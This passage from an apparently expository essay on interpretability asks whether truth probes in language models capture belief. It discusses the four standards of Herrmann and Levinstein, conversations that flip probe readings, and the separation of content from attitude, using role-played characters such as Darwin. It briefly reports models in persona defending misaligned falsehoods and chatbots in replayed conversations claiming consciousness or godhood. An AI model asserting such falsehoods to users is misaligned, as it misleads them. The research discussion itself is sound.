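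The model defended truths 35 percent of the time and misaligned falsehoods 56 percent of the time, so it isn't simply refusing to back down either. The original model defended truths more often than misaligned falsehoods. We might expect the new pattern from a character who enjoys misleading people, which would be closer to pretense, or lying, than to belief.

Claims that deny atrocities are different because the probe reading shifts (+0.29) along with the behavior, which makes them the best candidates for belief in the experiment. But the shift is less than a third of the distance between the false and true averages. And a model that usually defends false claims once someone inserts them gives misaligned answers only 6 percent of the time when asked open-ended questions. A defender of fragmented belief could say that the inserted claim activates a fragment that ordinary questions seldom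 activate.

### Four standards for a belief inside a network

The weight the probe shifts deserve depends on whether a truth probe detects anything like a belief. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards that an internal representation should meet to count as belief-like. They argue that no single standard is enough by itself, and each can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

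**Accuracy** means that the representation is mostly correct on subjects where the model ought to know the facts. True beliefs would help explain why the model performs so well. But on a list of settled facts, the true sentences also share many other properties, such as being easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that another team trained to read truth from a model's activations. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent.

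**Coherence** means that the readings fit together logically and stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should score the same as "the dog is to the left of the cup". Coherence is also too weak on its own, because what most Westerners believe could form a fairly coherent set, and so could everything that is true in some imaginary world. A list of what an educated Victorian accepted would be nearly as coherent, which matters a great deal for Darwin.

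**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading a model's beliefs works across subjects, so a probe trained on cities also works on plants. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against it, since the direction that separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement. A model could track the truth differently for each subject, but we would then have little hope of finding out what it believed about a new one.

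**Use** means that the model relies on the representation to produce its output. An experimenter can test this by altering the activations and checking whether the output changes. Suppose someone leaving the house in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If pushing the representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false makes the model recommend the newspaper, the model was probably using that representation.

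Sturgeon and colleagues' probes do well on accuracy and reasonably well on uniformity, since the researchers tested them on types of statement that weren't in the training data. The evidence for use is weaker. A claim's score predicts whether the character defends it, but nobody altered the score to see whether the defense changed. Their reported results also don't include rewordings of the same claim believed in the character's era, so we don't know whether a claim about the aether gets the same score when it refers to "the luminiferous medium" instead.

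*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard 2026) applied the four standards to several models, using probes trained on the network's main stream of activations and on single attention heads, the small components that carry information from one token to another. Large models did well on accuracy, and altering activations along the probe's direction reliably changed what the models did. Training a probe on varied data produced a direction that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard take the findings as a whole to support the view that language models can have attitudes such as belief, at least on undemanding functionalist accounts.

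We might expect moderate coherence if a model held many of its claims only in part, but imperfect probes could equally explain it. Either way, coherence is the most directly relevant standard for a claim that disappears when a user rewords the question, so a high score on the other three standards would not settle whether the model holds that claim true.

### Representations that change during a conversation

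Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs should be over time. Within a conversation, the answer turns out to matter a lot. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied yes-or-no questions in Gemma 3 27B, a model made by Google. They attached first "Yes" and then "No" to each question and recorded the activations as the network processed the answer. A probe then scored each answer for factuality. The margin for a set of questions is

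margin = Σ [score(correct answer) − score(incorrect answer)].

Suppose a probe scores a question's correct answer 2 and its incorrect answer −1. The question then adds 3 to the margin. If the two scores later swap, the question subtracts 3, and the probe classifies the incorrect answer as true.

The researchers first told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it a few reversed answers. The margin turned negative, which suggested that the probe had learned to detect the expected answer rather than the true one. So they trained a second probe on ordinary and reversed answers together, which forced it to rely on something that stayed the same when only the required answer changed.

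Even this better probe's readings flipped during longer conversations. In one conversation, where a chatbot discusses its own consciousness, the network at first represented denials of conscious experience as factual, but by the end it represented claims of conscious experience as factual. One could object that nobody knows the right answer to that question. In another, a chatbot praises the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin for questions about chakras flipped too, and Gemma's answers to them went from 77.8 percent correct to none correct. The margin for general science questions, such as whether sound can travel through space, stayed roughly the same throughout, and Gemma still answered 95 percent of them correctly.

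Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and has not changed its beliefs. Most of these conversations were transcripts that Gemma hadn't written, which the researchers replayed to it as though it had. A similar conversation with Gemma itself had much the same effect. The strongest evidence for role-playing comes from a script in which two chatbots argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the representation swings back and forth with the speaker. It seems more plausible that the probe is picking up what the current speaker holds to be true than that the model changes its mind with every line.

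Gemma's representations of related questions barely moved after it had apparently written a science fiction story about a civilization living inside the Sun. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name moved them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. This resembles quarantine, in which claims made in an explicit fiction stay inside it, whereas a role the model has played for several turns affects what the probe detects. The researchers tried only a few conversations and stories, and they don't know what mechanism produces the difference.

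These findings seem to conflict with those of Sturgeon and colleagues, who saw little movement when they prompted a model to be Darwin. The depth of the persona may explain the difference, but the replayed conversations suggest that how much the character has already said about the subject also matters. Sturgeon and colleagues scored single statements with no earlier discussion. If the model had spent ten turns as Darwin explaining the aether, the probe might have scored a statement about it very differently. An experimenter could test this, then end the role-play to see whether the score went back down.

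Lampinen and colleagues also found that steering a model by pushing its activations in the same direction could have opposite effects on its answers at different points in a conversation. A representation can therefore pass the test of use early on but later fail it, or shift the answers the opposite way.

### A claim marked true and the attitude taken to it

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a proposition from the attitude someone takes to it. One person can believe it will rain, another can want it to, and a third can merely suppose it will to work out whether a match would go ahead. Finding the proposition in a network doesn't tell us which attitude the network takes to it. Chalmers observes that probes work for belief-like attitudes, but that it isn't obvious how to extend them to other attitudes without independent information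 about, for example, the system's goals.

Training doesn't teach a truth probe this distinction, because researchers label its examples only as true or false, never as "true but only supposed" or "false but believed by the speaker". So a rise in the aether's score could reflect a changed belief, a record of what Darwin thinks, or a supposition the network makes for the sake of the role.

A simpler case shows how a network might handle content and attitude separately. Steele and Wen (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models short texts in which Anna believes that a cup is blue, although it is really red. Capable models correctly answer questions about both Anna's belief and the cup's real color. Steele and Wen found that the network keeps the color in a shared "slot", a part of its activations that doesn't mark whether the color is real or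 only believed. When the model reaches the question, a separate "router" selects whether to read out the color Anna believes or the real one.

Steele and Wen tested this by copying the slot's contents from a case about belief into one about reality, and the reverse. In three models, this moved the answer 87 to 95 percent of the way to the copied color, compared with 3 percent for their baseline. The router's effects, by contrast, hardly carried over from one kind of question to the other. A probe that read only the slot could detect "blue" but not whether the model represented the cup as blue or represented Anna as thinking it was blue.

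This research concerns colors in very short stories, and the model describes Anna from outside without playing her, so it would be risky to assume that Darwin's aether works the same way. If it does, belief and pretense would differ in which questions lead the network to read the claim out, so looking for a "true" label on the claim would be the wrong test. This difference is much like what philosophers mean by a functional role.

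As a step toward separating the two, Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to distinguish falsehoods the character would accept ("era-believed") from falsehoods he would reject ("era-false"). The probe was right 95.2 percent of the time, and its direction in the network was almost unrelated to that of the truth probe. The network therefore has the information it would need to keep what Darwin would say apart from what is true, as someone pretending must, but this doesn't show that it uses that information when it speaks as Darwin.

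They also used this second direction to check the deeply trained characters. If claims believed in the characters' eras had risen on the truth probe only because the network represented them as things the character would say, removing that direction from the activations should have removed the effect. On Llama, 61 percent of the effect remained, and it persisted for all fifteen characters. This makes it harder to explain the shift as the network only tracking what the character would say. But a single direction may not capture all of that information, and the conversations about chakras show that a careful correction for one kind of role-play can fail on another.

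A more decisive experiment would both alter the activations and end the role. Researchers could lower the aether claim's score on the truth probe in a deeply trained Darwin, then ask about the lamp twice, once in character and once after the user has asked for the assistant. If both answers changed, the model would be using the same representation in and out of character. If only Darwin's answer changed, the model would be using that representation for the role and drawing the assistant's physics from elsewhere.
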